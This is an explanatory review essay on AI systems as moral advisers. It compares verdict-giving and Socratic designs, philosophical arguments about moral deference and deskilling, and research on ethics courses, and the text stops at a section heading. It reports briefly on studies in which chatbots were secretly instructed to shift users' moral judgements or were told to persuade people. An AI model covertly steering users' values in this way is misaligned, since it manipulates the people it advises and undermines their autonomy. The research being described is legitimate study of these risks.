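# Artificial moral advisers: AI advice, ethics training and the risks of persuasion

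## What an artificial moral adviser is and how its effects are measured

An artificial moral adviser is an AI system that advises a person on what is right or wrong to do, even if it was not built for that purpose. Before the technology existed, philosophers proposed such systems as a means of moral enhancement, which is the deliberate improvement of people's moral judgement, motivation or conduct. Ethics courses and workplace training programmes have much the same aim, which raises the question of whether an AI's advice changes people more than a course does. Answering it requires experiments, and researchers must first decide what counts as a change.

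The term "artificial moral adviser" comes from Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*. They imagined software that would take your moral criteria and tell you which of your options fits them best, such as which eggs to buy if you care about hens or which bin to use if you care about recycling. This is a verdict-giving adviser, which recommends an option with or without reasons. Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, proposed a Socratic adviser instead, which asks questions and tests arguments but leaves the verdict to the user. In their design, the user proposes a solution, and the software checks the argument for it for wrong facts, vague concepts and bad logic before the user decides.

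Hardly anyone uses either of these designs. Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, found that the philosophical designs had remained theoretical while people increasingly took moral questions to large language models (LLMs), the AI behind chatbots, which is trained on large amounts of text to produce language. So today's artificial moral advisers are mostly general chatbots. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026), 44% of US adults use ChatGPT at least sometimes and 24% use Google's Gemini. It is harder to say how many of them want moral advice. Newsday reported a poll in which 27% of Americans took personal, emotional or social queries to chatbots, but that category includes entertainment and romantic chats. Some users clearly do want moral advice. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real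 conversations with an LLM, describes people asking "am I doing the right thing" about their spending, dating and careers, and being told firmly what they "should" and "must" do.

A general chatbot may act as more than one type of adviser, giving one user a verdict and another a series of questions, depending on how each asks. Its verdict can also change. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked ChatGPT directly how to split a £97 lottery prize between oneself and a malaria charity, and all 20 times it gave the charity everything. When the same model advised people who stood to win the money, the donations it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. Asking a chatbot about its moral views is therefore a poor way to find out what it will advise.

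### One dilemma, three replies

You have promised to sell your uncle your old laptop for $200, but then you find you could get $300 for it online. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used this dilemma in their experiments for *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. It has some advantages over the trolley problems used in moral philosophy, because people face choices like it, it sets a promise against money, and an observer could check what you did.

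Here is how three advisers might reply.

| Kind of reply | What you might read on the screen |
| --- | --- |
| Verdict | Sell the laptop to your uncle for $200. |
| Verdict with reasons | Sell the laptop to your uncle for $200. You gave him your word, and he may have stopped looking for another one because of it. If you back out now, he learns that your promises hold until a better offer turns up. |
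| Socratic | What did your uncle think you were promising? Has he done anything since then because he was counting on it? If he had found the same laptop elsewhere for $150, would you have thought him free to back out? |

The reasons a chatbot gives are little evidence that its verdict is right, because it can argue the other side just as fluently. For their experiments, Landes, Francis and Everett had an LLM write four sentences in favour of each option. The case for selling online has some merit, since you could put the extra $100 towards your education and your uncle will probably understand.

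Whether an adviser is Socratic depends partly on its wording and partly on how the user responds. A question can deliver a verdict, as in "Are you really going to break your word over $100?" Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) make this point in *Rage against the authority machines* with the example of a diner choosing between steak and a vegan pizza. They add that a flat assertion can set someone thinking if that person treats it as something to argue with.

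### Taking the adviser's word or weighing the reasons

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai explain two ways of learning from an adviser with the example of a friend who can either tell you that it is raining or point at the window. Either way you learn that it is raining, but when he points, you see the rain for yourself instead of relying on his word. Moral deference is adopting a moral view because an adviser holds it, not because you see the reasons for it. The alternative is to weigh the reasons and change your mind because they seem good.

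Suppose Anna and Ben both give up the $300 after talking to a chatbot. Anna does so because the chatbot told her to, and Ben because it pointed out something he hadn't considered, that his uncle might have stopped looking for a laptop. They now give the same answer about what should be done. But if they learn that the chatbot gives terrible advice, Anna no longer has a reason to keep the promise, while Ben still does. And if next month's problem is about subletting a flat, Anna has to ask again, while Ben may be able to work it out himself. Experimenters can use such differences, for instance by discrediting the adviser, or by removing the reasons and checking whether the recommendation alone persuades people just as well.

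Real cases are probably often mixed. You might partly see the point about your uncle and also trust the chatbot a little. Philosophers disagree about whether that is deference. Landes, Francis and Everett say it is if the adviser's word carries considerable weight. People can also defer to a reply full of reasons. Someone may glance at three sensible-looking sentences, decide that the adviser seems competent, and adopt the verdict without thinking about the uncle at all.

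### What an experiment can measure

Researchers could measure four things to find out whether advice about the laptop had any effect. They could ask for your judgement about the case, as Landes, Francis and Everett did with a slider running from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic one). They could ask what you intend to do with the laptop. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, define an intention as a self-instruction or decision to act. They could observe the act itself by finding out who ended up with the laptop and at what price. Or they could return some weeks later, when keeping another promise would leave you worse off, and observe what you do.

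These are easy to confuse. In a trial by Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, 75% of people who had discussed their health, career or relationships with a chatbot for 20 minutes later said they had followed its advice. The trial relied on these reports and did not observe what people did. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, secretly instructed a chatbot to push people's moral judgements up or down, and found that the judgements were still shifted two weeks later. The experiment did not require anyone to act on those judgements, and even participants' views on how severely to punish the wrongdoers moved little and inconsistently.

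Showing that advice caused a change requires knowing what would have happened without it. People who ask a chatbot about the laptop may already feel worse about breaking promises than people who don't, so comparing the two groups could mislead. Random assignment addresses this by letting chance decide who gets the advice, so that with enough people the groups start out alike on average. The people who don't get the advice form the control group. Maier and colleagues randomly assigned people to discuss the £97 with ChatGPT, to discuss it with another person, or not to discuss it. Other researchers, including Teng and colleagues, have the control group chat about a neutral topic, which helps separate the effect of the advice from the effect of chatting.

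Researchers preregister a study by recording their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data, so that readers can tell which findings were predicted. Without this record, a team could measure many outcomes and report only the ones that look significant. If it measures twenty unrelated outcomes, none of which the advice affects, it still has a 64% chance of at least one "statistically significant" result at the usual 5% threshold, and could write its paper around that result.

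The size of an effect usually comes in one of two units. For things that people either do or don't do, it is the percentage point (pp), the plain difference between two percentages. Say that 200 people get no advice about the laptop and 80 of them keep their promise, which is 40%. Another 200 get advice and 100 of them keep it, which is 50%. The effect is 10 pp. (It is also a 25% increase in kept promises, which sounds better in a press release.)

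For answers on a scale, researchers mostly use Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around the average. If the control group averages 10 on the slider, the advised group averages 16 and the standard deviation is 20, then d = (16 − 10) / 20 = 0.3. When the answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.3 means that a random person from the advised group scores higher than one from the control group about 58% of the time. Researchers, including Conner and Norman, customarily call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

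These labels can mislead, because a modest shift produces a large d when people's answers are close together. When the chatbot in Teng and colleagues' experiment argued for leniency, the average rating of an act's immorality fell from 7.48 to 6.98 on a nine-point scale, a half-point drop that they report as a d of 0.83. The same change in percentage points can also convert to different values of d, depending on the starting percentage. One common method converts a rise from 40% to 50% into a d of about 0.22, but a rise from 5% to 15% into about 0.67.

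### From judgement to act

Advice that affects one of the four outcomes sometimes has little effect on the others. Participants in Maier and colleagues' experiment found the chatbot's advice much more convincing than a human's (d = 0.91). Yet they gave the charity an average of £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after talking to nobody. If advice made no difference, a gap at least as big as the one between £25.80 and £30.40 would occur by chance about 11% of the time. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that the advice affected donations, though with around 150 people in each group it could have missed a modest effect.

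With the laptop, the obvious obstacle is that keeping the promise costs $100, while moving a slider towards "keep the promise" costs nothing. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn and colleagues (2018) made people choose between giving one mouse an electric shock and letting five other mice get it (the shock was fake, but the participants did not know that). People's answers to hypothetical dilemmas did not predict what they did. However, the hypothetical questions measured a general leaning towards sacrificing one to spare several, rather than what people thought they should do with these particular mice, so the comparison is not quite like for like.

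People don't always do what they intend. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, pooled 47 experiments that had succeeded in strengthening people's intentions. Intentions changed by an average d of 0.66 and behaviour by 0.36, a little more than half as much. Conner and Norman discuss several reasons for the gap. Sometimes the act proves harder than expected or another goal gets in the way, and often the intention itself doesn't last. In one study they cite, stable intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.60 (where 1 would be a perfect match) and unstable ones at only 0.27. For example, you may intend on Monday to sell your uncle the laptop for $200, but reconsider on Thursday when your car needs new brakes. Much of this research concerns exercise, diet and other health habits, so the same numbers may not hold for promises.

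People's actions can also change when their judgements barely do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots urged people in the UK to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, this raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points compared with a control group. But the persuasion strategies that changed the most opinions did not collect the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mainly from people who already did. Similarly, someone who already believes that you should keep your word to your uncle might still need encouragement to do it.

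Other evidence suggests a closer link between judgements and acts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI beat professional canvassers at changing attitudes, and its advantage carried over to donations of real money. Both studies used chatbots instructed to persuade, which differs from advising someone who asked for advice. Still, they make it hard to defend any fixed rule for predicting acts from judgements.

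### What "better than training" could mean

Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, asked whether AI could be more effective than human instruction at making people morally better. This question has at least four interpretations, and the answer can differ between them.

The simplest possibility is that the chatbot has a larger effect than the course. Testing this requires measuring both on the same outcome, because a d of 0.8 on a slider after a chat can't be ranked against a 5 percentage point increase in kept promises after a workshop. Ideally, a single trial would also randomly assign people to the chatbot or the course. Otherwise, the comparison also reflects differences between the participants, such as employees in a compliance workshop and people paid to answer online surveys.

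The effect might instead last longer. A course that adds 5 percentage points and still adds 5 two months later could easily do more good than a chatbot that adds 10 on the day and nothing by the following week. But you can keep using the chatbot after the course ends. If you consult it about every promise you make, it matters little to your uncle whether the effect of any one conversation wears off.

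Cost can reverse the ranking. In a hypothetical example, a workshop costs $200 per person and raises the share of people who keep a promise by 10 percentage points, which is $2,000 per additional kept promise. A chat that costs 10 cents and raises the share by 1 percentage point costs $10 per additional kept promise.

Finally, the change might be more the person's own, which is the reading Lara cares about. He argues that AI would do better than human instruction only if it built up people's capacity to decide for themselves, rather than steering their behaviour directly. By this standard, a chatbot that got everyone to keep their promises through sheer authority would have failed, even if the uncles were happy. One could reasonably reply that the uncles matter too. But researchers could at least test whether a chatbot meets the standard by taking it away, giving people a fresh case such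 as the sublet flat, and seeing what they do and whether they can explain why.

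## Arguments for and against taking moral advice from a machine

Lara's view that an adviser should leave people better able to decide for themselves is one side of a debate that began before anyone could build such an adviser. The opposing argument is that if a machine judges moral questions better than you do, ignoring it means treating other people worse than you had to.

### Designs that start from the user's values

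An old objection to moral enhancement is that people disagree about what is moral. Savulescu and Maslen (2015), in *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, answered that software could work from each user's values. You would rank values from a list, and the system would recommend whatever fitted your ranking. It would also monitor you and your surroundings for things that impair judgement, such as lack of sleep, a long time without food, heat or noise. They argued that this would increase your autonomy by helping you overcome psychological limitations.

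In *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement*, Klincewicz (2016) argued that the system was too weak to guide anyone's behaviour. He proposed software that would argue with its users, using theories such as utilitarianism (do whatever produces the most good overall) and Kantianism (act only on principles that everyone could follow).

Giubilini and Savulescu described an adviser that keeps the user's values and is modelled on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer". In 1952 Firth proposed that a moral statement is one to which an ideal observer would react in a certain way, for instance with approval. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can picture all of them at once, has no stake in the outcome, feels no distorting emotion, judges consistently and is otherwise a normal person. Critics objected that no human fits the description, but Giubilini and Savulescu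 thought software might come closer.

Unlike Firth's observer, which gives everyone the same verdict, the proposed adviser bases its advice on your principles. Its "you ought to do this" is short for "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". Your principles also determine which facts it collects, since someone who worries about hens needs different facts from someone who worries about wages. If you can't state your principles, the software asks you about cases and infers your principles from your answers. You could also pick a ready-made version, such as one programmed by Catholic experts. Whatever your values, "moral filters" would stop it from advising you to kill or steal.

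One of their examples shows what such an adviser might fix. In the 1990s, governments imposed military quarantines in response to outbreaks of plague in Zaire and India, but not for HIV, tuberculosis or malaria, which caused more illness and death. Most people think that governments should restrict liberty only when they have to. The sudden, unfamiliar disease frightened people into forgetting this principle, and software that compared the rates of illness and death might have reminded them of it.

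Lara objects that once you have entered your values, you only have to accept or reject the result. You don't need to understand how the advice follows from your values, so without the software you would probably decide no better than before. He notes that Savulescu and Maslen thought their system might encourage deference more than "deep reflection". This seems acceptable when you are choosing a recycling bin or a box of eggs, as few people want to become better at identifying plastics, but it matters more when you are deciding what you owe your uncle.

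### The Socratic assistant and the human teacher

The assistant that Lara and Deckers proposed has the user answer first and then questions the answer. Lara's later version, SocrAI, adds virtual reality so that users can see a situation from someone else's position. He wants users to understand what the other person thinks and feels, but he doesn't want the software to make them want to help, because that would push a value on them. For the same reason, SocrAI has no built-in theory of right and wrong, though it does have built-in standards of good reasoning.

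To find out whether the machine adds anything, Lara compares it with a human teacher who uses the same method and databases. He thinks the machine is better in most respects. It can search more sources without tiring, is available at any hour and in many languages, and lacks the biased emotions that people evolved to have. The human's clearest advantage was conversation, because the virtual assistants of 2021 were slow and missed nuances. LLMs have since removed much of that advantage, along with the high price that Lara expected would keep many people from using the assistant.

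Lara has a harder time showing that the assistant would motivate users, because one that only examines arguments might improve their moral judgement without changing their behaviour. He replies that people care more about conclusions they have worked for. He also expects them to take a machine's objections more seriously than a teacher's, because they think of machines as reliable. The evidence on trust is mixed. Participants in Maier and colleagues' experiment found a chatbot's advice more convincing than a person's, but *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* (Kim and Ahn, 2026) cites research in which people trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, particularly when the advice was utilitarian.

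Lara prefers AI to a human teacher only if the AI builds up users' own capacity to decide. To meet this condition, the assistant should have no human or animal form and should not mirror users' emotions to win trust, since users who grow attached to it may come to depend on it or become easy to manipulate. It should also let them stop at any point and ask where its information came from. A friendly general-purpose chatbot meets few of these requirements, so Lara's argument gives it little support. Lara also compares two imaginary instructors, without testing either on real pupils. He concedes that many users will dislike the questioning, and that perhaps only people who already value an examined life will be willing to go through with it.

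### Google Morals

Suppose a verdict-giving adviser works, and you know it works. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines an app that answers moral questions the way Google Maps gives directions. Relying on the moral app bothers many people, though hardly anyone minds relying on the map. *A plea for moral deference* notes that philosophers have called moral deference "unacceptable", "off-putting" and "fishy". This is puzzling if moral questions have right answers. The philosopher Sarah McGrath, quoted in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, points out that some people should then be better than others at finding those answers, and that deferring to them should seem no odder than deferring about geography.

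Howell thinks the problem with taking a machine's moral advice depends partly on what you rely on it for. If a chatbot tells you how much hens suffer in cages and you stop buying the eggs, you have relied on it for a fact, which seems harmless. Asking it to weigh your loyalty to your uncle against your need for money is a little more troubling, because it is then applying your values for you, perhaps without your knowing which ones. Asking it whether promises matter at all and adopting its answer is the most troubling. Giubilini and Savulescu designed their adviser to supply facts and apply the user's values, so it avoids the most serious form of this objection, but a general chatbot will answer all three kinds of question.

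A popular explanation for unease about moral advice from a machine is that you can be told what is right without understanding why. Alison Hills, whose account Howell quotes, treats understanding why something is wrong as a set of abilities. Someone who understands can follow an explanation, give one in their own words, and work from the reasons to the conclusion and back, including in similar cases. Anna, who kept her promise because the chatbot told her to, may be unable to do most of this.

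Howell thinks Hills has found part of the answer, and he gives two examples. Ursula reliably does the right thing and feels the right way about it, and she seems admirable even though she can't explain why it is right. Sam has written one dissertation for utilitarianism and one against it, can argue either side of any case, and asks the app which side is true. Something still seems wrong with Sam, although he understands a lot.

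Howell's own explanation is that deference bypasses character. You might believe a critic who says that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera and still feel nothing when you hear it. Similarly, you can learn from an app that suffering is bad and still not care. Someone who looks up every moral question shows a virtuous wish to get things right, but doesn't thereby show honesty or kindness. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai add, drawing on Howell, that there is something insincere about going vegan only because a philosopher friend said you should.

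Howell still accepts that you should perhaps almost always follow the advice when finding the answer yourself would take a lot of time or effort, because otherwise you may well do something wrong. He only says that seeing the answer for yourself would have been better. He also denies that deference destroys autonomy, since you can freely choose to consult the app and to ignore what it says. Lara would disagree, but he has a more demanding idea of autonomy, in which you act on values you have examined and made your own.

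Another objection, which Landes, Voinea and Uszkai take from the philosopher Iskra Fileva, is that people work out moral questions together, so someone who only defers free-rides on everyone else's thinking. This seems more pressing when millions of people consult the same few models. Each model might make fewer mistakes than its users do, but if everyone who asks gets the same wrong answer, there will be few people left who could notice the mistake.

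### When the adviser is the better judge

In *Moral Deference*, Enoch (2014) argues that you ought to minimise the risk of doing wrong, at least when all else is equal. So if an expert is more likely than you to be right, deferring is sometimes a duty, and even admirable.

Say that you get 30% of hard cases wrong and the adviser gets 10% wrong. Each case has two options, and each mistake wrongs one person. Over 100 cases, you would wrong 30 people by following your own judgement and 10 by following the adviser's. If your mistakes are independent of each other, the cases divide like this:

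| | Adviser right | Adviser wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You right | 63 | 7 |
| You wrong | 27 | 3 |

You and the adviser disagree in 34 cases, and the adviser is right in 27 of them. So overruling it whenever you feel sure is a bad policy, unless feeling sure is a good guide to which 7 cases it got wrong. A critic who still refuses to defer has to say that understanding or virtue is worth wronging 20 more people, which sounds self-indulgent. Howell doesn't say this, so he and Enoch disagree more about how to feel about deferring than about whether to do it.

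Enoch also explains the feeling by saying that moral emotions respond to the particular things that make an act right or wrong. A decent nephew keeps a promise to his uncle because he cares about his uncle. Someone who defers may keep the same promise only because he cares about doing whatever turns out to be right, which is a colder motive.

The "all else equal" clause matters because if the adviser's mistakes were on average more than three times as harmful as yours, you would do less damage on your own. But you can accept the argument and still think for yourself. If you reach a verdict before asking, then in the 66 cases where you and the adviser agree, you are both wrong in only 3, or about 5%. Where you disagree, the adviser is wrong about 21% of the time, so those cases deserve more thought. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) defends a similar policy of treating any AI recommendation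 as part of your total evidence. If you have information the chatbot lacks, for example that your uncle has already bought another laptop, its excellent record shouldn't count for much.

### How would you know the error rate?

Enoch's conclusion depends on that 10%, but there is no list of correct answers to moral dilemmas to check it against. Suppose you compare your verdicts with the adviser's on 100 cases and find that you agree on 66. The error rates above would produce this result, but so would an adviser who is wrong in 30% of cases when you are wrong in 10%, so you can't work out from agreement alone which of you should defer.

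A third judge would help if their mistakes were independent of yours and the adviser's. A friend who errs in 20% of cases would agree with the adviser 74% of the time and with you only 62% of the time, which suggests that you are the least reliable of the three. But people from one culture share blind spots, and models learn from what those people wrote, so all three judges may agree because they make the same mistakes. Three slave owners in 1800, for example, would have taken their agreement about slavery as evidence that they were reliable.

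Howell discusses a version of this problem, in which checking a moral expert's record seems to require the knowledge you wanted from the expert. He doesn't think this rules out trusting one. You might be a good judge of one kind of case, test the adviser there, and then trust it on others. You can also take other people's word for its reliability, as you do with scientists. And if you had to verify every source before believing it, you could never rely on a stranger's directions.

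These replies are less convincing for chatbots. The cases where you can confidently judge a chatbot's advice tend to be easy, and one that does well on them may still do badly on hard ones. Other people's endorsements may not help much either. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which people rated LLMs' moral advice as comparable to or better than that of professional ethicists. It also cites findings that models' judgements of particular cases depart from their stated principles, and that their justifications change depending on who the user seems to be. Nor do good reasons guarantee good choices. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), a study of 13 LLMs, found that some made choices that rank low on a scale of moral development but gave justifications that rank high on it.

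Asking an adviser the same questions twice can help establish a minimum error rate. Kim and Ahn note that an LLM may give different verdicts when someone puts the same dilemma to it twice. If only one of two options is right, one of those verdicts must be wrong. So an adviser that gives different verdicts on 20% of repeated dilemmas has an average error rate of at least 10%. The same test can't establish a maximum, because an adviser that always repeats its verdicts might be consistently wrong.

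Enoch's principle still holds despite all this, but it becomes harder to apply. It is most useful where you can check for yourself that the adviser has an advantage, for instance because it often points out facts you had missed. You have much less evidence that it is better at judging whether promises matter more than money.

### Losing the skill

Even a reliable adviser might make you worse at managing without it. Moral deskilling means losing the ability to make moral judgements because you don't practise making them. Vallor (2014), in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, adapted the idea from debates about factory automation, which had devalued the skills of machinists. She argues that no single procedure works in every situation, so you have to learn to notice what matters, and this takes repeated practice. If a device notices for you, you get less practice. Without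 moral skills, you can't develop practical wisdom, the ability to judge well in particular circumstances.

Vallor's examples were automated weapons, new media and social robots. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai apply the argument to moral advisers, citing research that links habitual GPS use to worse spatial memory. One could object that nobody needs to read maps any more, but Landes and colleagues reply that map reading is only a means of getting somewhere, whereas moral skill is valuable in itself and part of being human, so becoming a better cook or driver wouldn't make up for losing it.

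Vallor also thought that technology could improve moral skills, though she said that market and cultural forces were not pushing it that way. *TWCF Project Description*, a research plan from the Australian National University, suggests that automating some moral decisions would free people for the most demanding parts of their personal relationships. It might, although people could also spend the time on other things.

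How much practice in moral reasoning you lose by asking a machine depends on what you would have done otherwise. You lose an evening's practice if you get an instant verdict on the laptop instead of agonising over it. But if you would have sold it online without a thought, the chat may have been your only moral reflection of the week.

Suppose, though, that years of reliance raise your unaided error rate from 30% to 40%. The adviser still prevents 20 mistakes in every 100 cases you bring to it, but you now make 10 more in every 100 you handle alone. If you handle more than twice as many cases alone as with help, you make more mistakes overall than if you had never used the adviser. That could easily happen, because many moral decisions come up in the middle of a conversation, when you can't stop to ask for advice.

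### Advisers that inspire

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai think that better design can avoid deskilling. They contrast authority machines, which issue directives for users to follow, with inspiration machines, which give users something to think through for themselves. An inspiring adviser doesn't have to be an expert, or even sincere. In their example, a biologist has a colleague who likes to joke that the biologist messed up the statistics in her latest paper. One day the joke makes the biologist think back to her draft, and she realises that she did make a mistake.

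This avoids much of the problem of the unknown error rate, because she found the mistake herself and didn't have to trust him. Whether the adviser understands anything also matters less. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that good answers to moral cases do not show that an LLM has moral understanding. That is a worry if you plan to take an LLM's word, but much less of one if you only want it to raise considerations you can assess.

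The drawback is that you again rely on your own judgement. If its prompts reduced your errors from 30% to 22% of cases, you would still wrong 12 more people in every 100 cases than if you deferred to the adviser that errs in 10% of them. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai can accept this because they define moral enhancement as improving people's motives and say that consequences matter less for this purpose. Enoch's argument is about the people who bear those consequences, and it gives them no reason to be satisfied with better motives.

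Proponents also admit a practical difficulty. Users have to take the adviser seriously enough to think about its questions, but not so seriously that they simply obey. A biologist who is asked whether she ran the right tests will usually laugh if the question comes from a joker and check if it comes from a colleague trained in statistics, but the colleague's expertise could just as easily make her defer to him.

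Conversation doesn't solve this by itself. *Are You Sure This is What You Really Want?*, a paper on chatbots that make recommendations, points out that people can answer every question from their immediate desires without reflecting. It proposes more inquisitive questions, but these would make the chatbot more annoying to use, which is a problem for any company that wants people to come back.

### Correcting values and staying neutral

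If a user ranks money first and family last, an adviser tuned to those values will tell him to sell his laptop online, and the advice will be right by his own standards. Giubilini and Savulescu reply that such advice will sometimes surprise users into thinking again. A committed utilitarian whose adviser tells her to give away most of her income might decide to give a third of it, or conclude that utilitarianism is too demanding. They call this moving towards reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's principles and judgements about particular cases fit together.

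So a tuned adviser can help to correct values that conflict with each other or with your reactions. It does nothing for the money-first user if he feels no conflict, and Giubilini and Savulescu acknowledge that he would judge its advice by the same criteria he had given it. Their filters wouldn't help either, because they are meant for things like killing and stealing. Giubilini and Savulescu also suggest that the software could offer alternative values, report what admired moral leaders chose, and perhaps even act as a "persuader". That might well change his mind, but the correction would come from values someone else had put into the software.

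Lara hopes to avoid choosing anyone's values by building in only standards of reasoning. He answers the objection that this would produce people who can argue for anything by saying that many moral views fail once you demand consistency, clear concepts and accurate facts. That may be true, but a consistent and well-informed egoist would pass. Lara also requires moral reasons to hold up from an impersonal standpoint that gives everyone equal consideration, which might rule out the egoist. He regards this requirement as part of what makes a reason moral, but someone who thinks that family comes first could fairly call it a substantive value.

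Even an assistant that checked only logic and facts would have to choose which questions to ask. Asking what your uncle was counting on makes the promise seem important, while asking what else you could do with $100 makes keeping it seem expensive. Both questions are reasonable, and logic doesn't determine which should come first.

*Limitations of Computational Morality* cites evidence that recent ChatGPT models give rather utilitarian answers, and warns that this could influence users' judgements without their noticing. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that LLMs can also argue from several incompatible moral perspectives. This would be more useful if the adviser laid the perspectives out side by side than if it picked the one its user seemed to want.

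Complete neutrality therefore looks unattainable, but researchers could measure how far an assistant departs from it by having people on opposite sides of a question use the assistant and checking whether it moves one group more than the other. A difference would be hard to interpret, because one side might have had worse arguments to begin with.

### The empirical claims behind the arguments

Enoch's argument holds only if the adviser is accurate and users can tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones. People who defer to any fluent advice will follow a bad adviser as readily as a good one. Experimenters can test whether users can tell the difference by giving some participants bad advice.

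Hills's account implies that people who take a moral verdict on trust will struggle to judge a slightly different case. Howell's view suggests that they may also not come to care about what made the act wrong. They should be compared with people who received reasons or worked alone, because many people struggle with new cases anyway.

Deskilling would take longer to detect. Researchers would have to give some people an adviser for months, take it away, and compare their judgements with those of people who never had one. They would also have to score moral judgement without an answer key. They could score whether people notice relevant facts, stay consistent and can explain their judgements, but Ursula would do badly on explanation.

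The case for Socratic advisers assumes that answering questions builds skills that receiving verdicts doesn't, and that users will put up with the questions. Lara's comparison also assumes that a machine can do this better than a teacher. Designers have gone ahead without settling any of these assumptions. Kim and Ahn's adviser, published in September 2026, has several LLMs propose principles, raise objections and weigh the two sides of a dilemma. They ran it 500 times in each of four configurations. Versions that divided the work among several models scored higher for giving reasons and for fitting moral norms, but the system's own LLMs did the scoring. Kim and Ahn write that it is still "a hypothesis" that the system helps people judge better.

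## Trials of ethics courses and training programmes

Universities and employers have run ethics courses for decades, and researchers have tested many of them. Most courses teach people something about ethics, and some improve how they reason about it. The effect on conduct is less certain because few researchers have observed how people behave afterwards, but on average it looks weak. A few programmes have changed behaviour, including a philosophy class after which students bought less meat and a course after which police officers used less force.

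### The average course

A meta-analysis averages the effects found in many studies. Waples, Antes and colleagues (2009), in *A meta-analytic investigation of business ethics instruction*, combined results from 25 business ethics programmes and concluded that the programmes had a "minimal impact" on ethical perceptions, behaviour and awareness. *A Meta-Analysis of Ethics Instruction Effectiveness in the Sciences* reports a "modest" overall effect across 26 programmes.

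In 2017 Watts and colleagues published a larger meta-analysis of ethics teaching in the sciences, with 66 studies. The average effect depended heavily on what the studies measured:

| Outcome | Average effect (d) | Number of effects averaged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | 0.78 | 27 |
| Moral reasoning | 0.39 | 47 |
| Moral judgement | 0.25 | 13 |

Knowledge is the easiest of these to improve. A test question might be which of several activities doesn't count as a contribution to a scientific paper, and people can learn that in an afternoon. Scores on the Defining Issues Test, a common measure of moral reasoning, change slowly. The test presents several dilemmas and measures how consistently people put principled reasons ahead of self-interest and convention.

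Averaging such different outcomes can mislead. In the same meta-analysis, courses shorter than eight hours had an average effect of 0.61, compared with 0.39 for courses of 16 hours or more. This gap more likely arose because researchers often tested short courses on knowledge and long ones on judgement than because extra teaching makes people worse.

The table includes no measures of behaviour. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, point out that Watts and colleagues did not try to assess behaviour, because almost all the studies had measured reasoning, attitudes or knowledge of the rules. They knew of no earlier controlled experiment on whether university philosophy classes change students' behaviour in real life.

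*What is working, what is not, and what we need to know*, a meta-analysis of company training and business school courses, found that focused, workshop-based programmes for professionals worked especially well. It also found considerable problems with many of the measures of success, so it is unclear what these programmes did especially well.

Another meta-analysis covered 30 studies of training in research integrity (such as handling data honestly and giving authors fair credit), published between 1990 and early 2020. Its behaviour category included what people planned to do and how confident they felt about doing it, so a course could score well in that category without anyone having seen a student act.

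Training can also backfire. *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers’ use of questionable research practices* reports that the results did not support the main prediction and that the intervention seemed to encourage people to rationalise. *Ethics Interventions*, a University of Calgary review, cites a more successful case, in which nursing students scored higher on ethical decision-making after a course that had them investigate problems for themselves.

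### Discussing a case or practising it

The integrity meta-analysis also compared styles of teaching. Theoretical courses involved no concrete problems. Deliberative courses had students discuss concrete cases without considering the psychology and emotions involved. Practical courses had students work out how they themselves would handle a problem and the feelings and pressures that come with it.

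Suppose a PhD student finds that her supervisor has deleted inconvenient data. A deliberative class might discuss whether the deletion was wrong and whom it harmed. In a practical class, you might play the student and have to raise the matter with the supervisor, who will write your reference.

Practical courses, such as those using role play, coaching or an interactive novel, had larger effects than deliberative ones on moral judgement and, unexpectedly, on knowledge. The particular method mattered less than whether the course was practical. Yet in a survey of 99 people who teach research integrity in Europe, half considered case discussion the best approach.

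Teaching the official guidelines helped people learn the rules but did not improve their judgement, and courses that left the guidelines out tended to do best across all outcomes. One suggested reason is that people resist conclusions they haven't reached for themselves, which fits Lara's view that people care more about conclusions they have worked for.

These findings are less secure than they sound. Nobody randomly assigned the courses to be practical or deliberative, and teachers who organise role plays may be better teachers anyway. The researchers also tried hundreds of combinations of explanatory factors and kept those that fitted best. A model chosen this way may partly fit noise, and their final model for judgement accounts for 98% of the variation between studies, which is suspiciously high for such messy data.

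The average effect on judgement was also fairly small, at 0.33 after correcting for possible unpublished studies. Its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, ran from 0.16 to 0.50. No course in the analysis significantly improved scores on the Defining Issues Test, even when it had large effects on other measures. People may have become better at handling research cases without becoming better at moral reasoning in general.

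A Socratic adviser that only examines arguments would resemble a deliberative course with one student. If practice does work better than discussion, such an adviser uses the weaker method.

### A class on the ethics of meat

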